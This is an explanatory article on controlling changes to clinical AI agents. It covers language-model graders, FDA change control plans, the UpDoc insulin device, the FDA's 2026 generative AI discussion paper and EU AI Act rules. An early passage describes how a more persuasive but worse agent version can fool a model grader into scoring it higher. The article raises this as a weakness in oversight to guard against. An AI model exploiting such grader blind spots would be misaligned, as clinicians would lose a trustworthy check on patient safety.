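The person who wrote an edit usually wants it to pass, so somebody else should judge the results. Ordinary code can check much of the refill agent's work, such as whether it looked up the blood test and whether it sent the renewal. Written notes and replies to patients are harder to judge, and clinicians may not have time to read thousands of them after every edit.

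Hyperscribe's developers used a language model as the grader, and the FDA is considering requirements for such graders. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the agency wants expert judges to be independent of both the device's maker and the model's developer, and would expect the same of a language model used as a judge. That would presumably stop a maker from grading an agent with another model from the same company.

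Innolitics, a consultancy that sells this kind of testing, proposed in 2024 that engineers and radiologists audit the automated grader against acceptance rates above 95%, and that a second model check it too. The refill clinic also needs to know what share of unsafe renewals the grader finds, because a grader that called every request safe would agree with the clinicians 95% of the time and miss all the unsafe ones.

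A team comparing two versions also needs to know whether the grader is equally good at finding errors in both. Suppose that in 400 notes the old version makes 20 errors and the new version makes 30, but the new version writes more persuasively. If the grader finds 90% of the old version's errors (18) and half of the new version's (15), the worse version gets the better score. To guard against this, clinicians can read a random sample of the notes that the grader passed from both versions, without knowing which version wrote each note.

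The grader is also a model with a prompt, so it needs its own pinned version and change records. If the grader's model changes between the two tests, the agent's score may change even though nobody has edited the agent. The clinic can check for this by having the new grader rescore the old outputs.

### Change control plans for medical devices

If an agent is a medical device, some changes need the regulator's approval. In the United States, the maker of a moderate-risk device often gets it onto the market by submitting a 510(k) notification, in which the maker argues that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A later change needs a new notification if it could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or is a major change in its intended use.

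A predetermined change control plan lets the maker agree some of those changes in advance. The FDA (2024) published recommendations for plans covering AI devices in December of that year. A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications states exactly what the maker may change and within what limits.
- The modification protocol states how the maker will develop, test and release each change, and what result it must achieve.
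- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks, including how the changes might affect one another.

If the refill agent were a cleared device, its plan might allow thresholds from 0.88 to 0.97, require a test on 1,200 requests for each change, and specify what happens if the threshold and the model change in the same month.

A plan removes only the need for a new submission. In its clearance letter for an insulin product called UpDoc, the FDA (2025) notes that makers must review, approve and document changes to a device's design whether or not those changes need the agency's review. Device makers therefore cannot use the lowest level in the table for even a trivial design change, because someone must approve it.

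### UpDoc

UpDoc is the most useful public example because it combines a conversational agent with a treatment decision. The FDA cleared it and its change control plan on 23 December 2025 (K253281). It helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A doctor or other provider sets the treatment plan, including the starting dose, the maximum dose and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports blood sugar, meals, symptoms and insulin taken by typing or talking to the "UpDoc Agent". The software then calculates the next dose from the provider's plan.

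The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* refers to six categories of permitted modification but lists only five. The company's summary also lists five. The right-hand column below adds the nearest equivalent for the refill agent.

| Permitted modification | Examples in the FDA's summary | Similar change to the refill agent |
|---|---|---|
| Default values and clinical definitions | The maximum insulin dose a provider can set; what counts as a symptom of low blood sugar | Moving a threshold or redefining an overdue test |
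| Insulin products | Newly approved insulins and their dosing ranges | Adding a drug to the permitted list |
| Dosing features | Carbohydrate counting; sliding scales | Adding a dose calculation |
| User interface | Instructions in Spanish or Mandarin; new layouts | Translating messages to patients |
| Ways to enter data | A new glucose monitor; voice commands | Connecting a second laboratory |

Several of these would go to the refill clinic's committee. Changing which symptoms the software recognises could be a safety-rule change, since UpDoc may respond to a symptom by changing the dose, or by locking and sending the patient for medical help. The plan allows such changes without a new submission because the tests and limits are already settled, not because they are minor changes.

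Every modification must pass all of its automated tests, including the regression tests. Data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly, and no unit conversion may be wrong. Experts also review each change. UpDoc must tell users what it changed and keep records that link every modification to its reason and tests.

The dosing logic must also stay deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose. This makes a 100% pass rate realistic. A language model that handled each case correctly 99.5% of the time would complete 400 cases without an error only about 13% of the time. A clinic can require a 100% pass rate from the code that enforces a drug list, but it needs a different standard for the model, such as a limit on unsafe renewals with a confidence bound.

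The limits on the dosing features are less clear. The FDA's summary permits carbohydrate counting and corrections before meals but forbids changes to "core clinical decision-making". The company describes the same category as expanding existing options "within the cleared dosing logic". The boundary between a new dosing feature and new dosing logic presumably depends on detailed specifications missing from the public summaries.

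Neither summary mentions a language model or lists model versions or prompts among the permitted modifications. Innolitics describes UpDoc as a narrow language-model function that clinicians supervise, and MedTech Dive says the company uses agentic AI to follow up with patients between visits. The full plan is not public, so we can't tell from these omissions how UpDoc controls changes to a model or prompt.

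Such changes could matter even though the dose calculation is fixed. If a patient says her blood sugar is 70 and a conversational system records 170, the software could calculate the dose correctly but from the wrong reading. UpDoc limits the harm from such errors by capping each adjustment at 20% by default and asking for the provider's review when the dose keeps falling. The FDA's summary reports usability studies with patients and providers but no clinical trial.

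Before making a change outside the plan, UpDoc must evaluate whether the change needs a new submission. Under the FDA's letter, UpDoc would break federal device law if it made a significant change without a required submission. That gives the company some reason to stay within the plan's limits, but the company is also the first to judge whether a change falls outside them.

### The FDA's discussion paper

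On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. On the paper's web page, the agency states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. Formal policy could be months or years away, according to a summary by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

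The FDA's paper ranks functions by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the change-control options under consideration, which run from a note in the maker's own quality records to FDA authorisation before the change. This is roughly the same range as the five levels above. But the agency hasn't said which changes would need which treatment, and in one of its 26 questions it asks which could stay within the maker's own system.

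Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the company supplying the underlying model can influence when a device refuses a request, how it formats its output and how versions are managed. The FDA asks how device makers should detect and respond to changes by the supplier, and mentions contracts and technical controls. Innolitics had earlier proposed repeating a performance test every night.

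The existing rules handle this case badly. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that, after release, the FDA's quality rules trigger new verification when the design changes, but generative AI can drift without any distinct change. If a model supplier alters its model without notice, the device maker has made no design change, so the rules don't trigger new verification.

The FDA also suggests a voluntary file in which developers could confidentially describe their models and their commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their applications but would still have to show that their own devices were safe. The file would help only if developers took part, and the paper concedes that they have limited incentive to disclose this information.

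The most disputed idea is to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this because, it argues, a study before launch tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring catches failures nobody predicted. Lenz doubts that the agency will make the trade, because the agency has suggested similar trades before and been reluctant to adopt them. Monitoring is weakest against rare harms, which a small random sample can easily miss. The trade looks better for devices whose mistakes are frequent, visible and easy to reverse.

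The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that they came from patients, providers and device companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and model developers, wants requirements to rise gradually with risk. It also argues that a tool shouldn't count as riskier just because patients use it, since a qualified person may check its output before anyone acts. That is reasonable for a tool with such a check, but a refill agent that sends prescriptions by itself doesn't have one.

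Provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The argument is strong for a model update that the hospital never saw, but weaker for a prompt or threshold that the hospital edited itself, because the maker may not have seen the edit. Whoever makes a change should probably be responsible for testing it, which is another reason to record who made it.

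Some clinicians also support local testing. In comments on an earlier FDA request about AI devices in general, the American College of Radiology (ACR) wrote that hospitals should reassess a model after each version update and record the update in their monitoring database. In response to the same request, the trade group AdvaMed opposed uniform monitoring rules and asked the FDA to rely on makers' existing quality systems, MedTech Dive reports. AdvaMed also wants the agency to use change control plans so that patients get improvements sooner, according to 24x7's *AdvaMed Unveils AI Policy Roadmap to Guide Medtech Regulation and Innovation*.

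These positions are partly compatible, because a maker could test an update once for all its customers and each hospital could then test it on a smaller set of its own cases. They conflict when a hospital wants to delay an update that the maker wants to release to everyone at the same time.

### European rules

Under the European Union's 2024 AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must repeat the conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements) after a "substantial modification". This is a change made after the system goes on the market that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

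Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so the Act allows something like the American plans. The explicit exemption is for systems that continue to learn after release, which doesn't obviously describe an agent whose prompt people edit by hand. But the definition of substantial modification covers only unplanned changes, so a written plan should probably help for such an agent too.

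The Act also treats a hospital as the provider, with the provider's duties, if it substantially modifies a high-risk system it bought. A hospital should therefore check whether the vendor's assessment allowed for changes to the safety rules before editing them.

The Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027 to AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028 at the latest. Under either date, the rules do not yet apply to these devices, but existing EU device law already requires makers of higher-risk devices to get outside approval for some changes.

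### Agents that are not medical devices

Many clinical agents may never be reviewed by a device regulator. Covington reports that the FDA acknowledges some agentic systems may fall outside device regulation, and Innolitics thinks an AI tool that only writes documentation may be one of them. In Europe, the AI Act treats some software as high-risk even if it isn't a device, including systems that triage emergency patients or that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services, but a note-writing agent would usually fall into neither category.

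For such agents, control depends on privacy law, notice clauses in contracts, the hospital's own policy and sometimes a special arrangement such as Utah's agreement with Doctronic. None of these necessarily requires a test before someone edits a prompt, so the hospital has to set that requirement itself. Like the FDA, it can consider how independently the agent acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A documentation agent that drops a penicillin allergy from the chart can cause a fatal prescription months later, so the clinical committee should review any change to what the agent leaves out of a note, even though no regulator will ask to see it.
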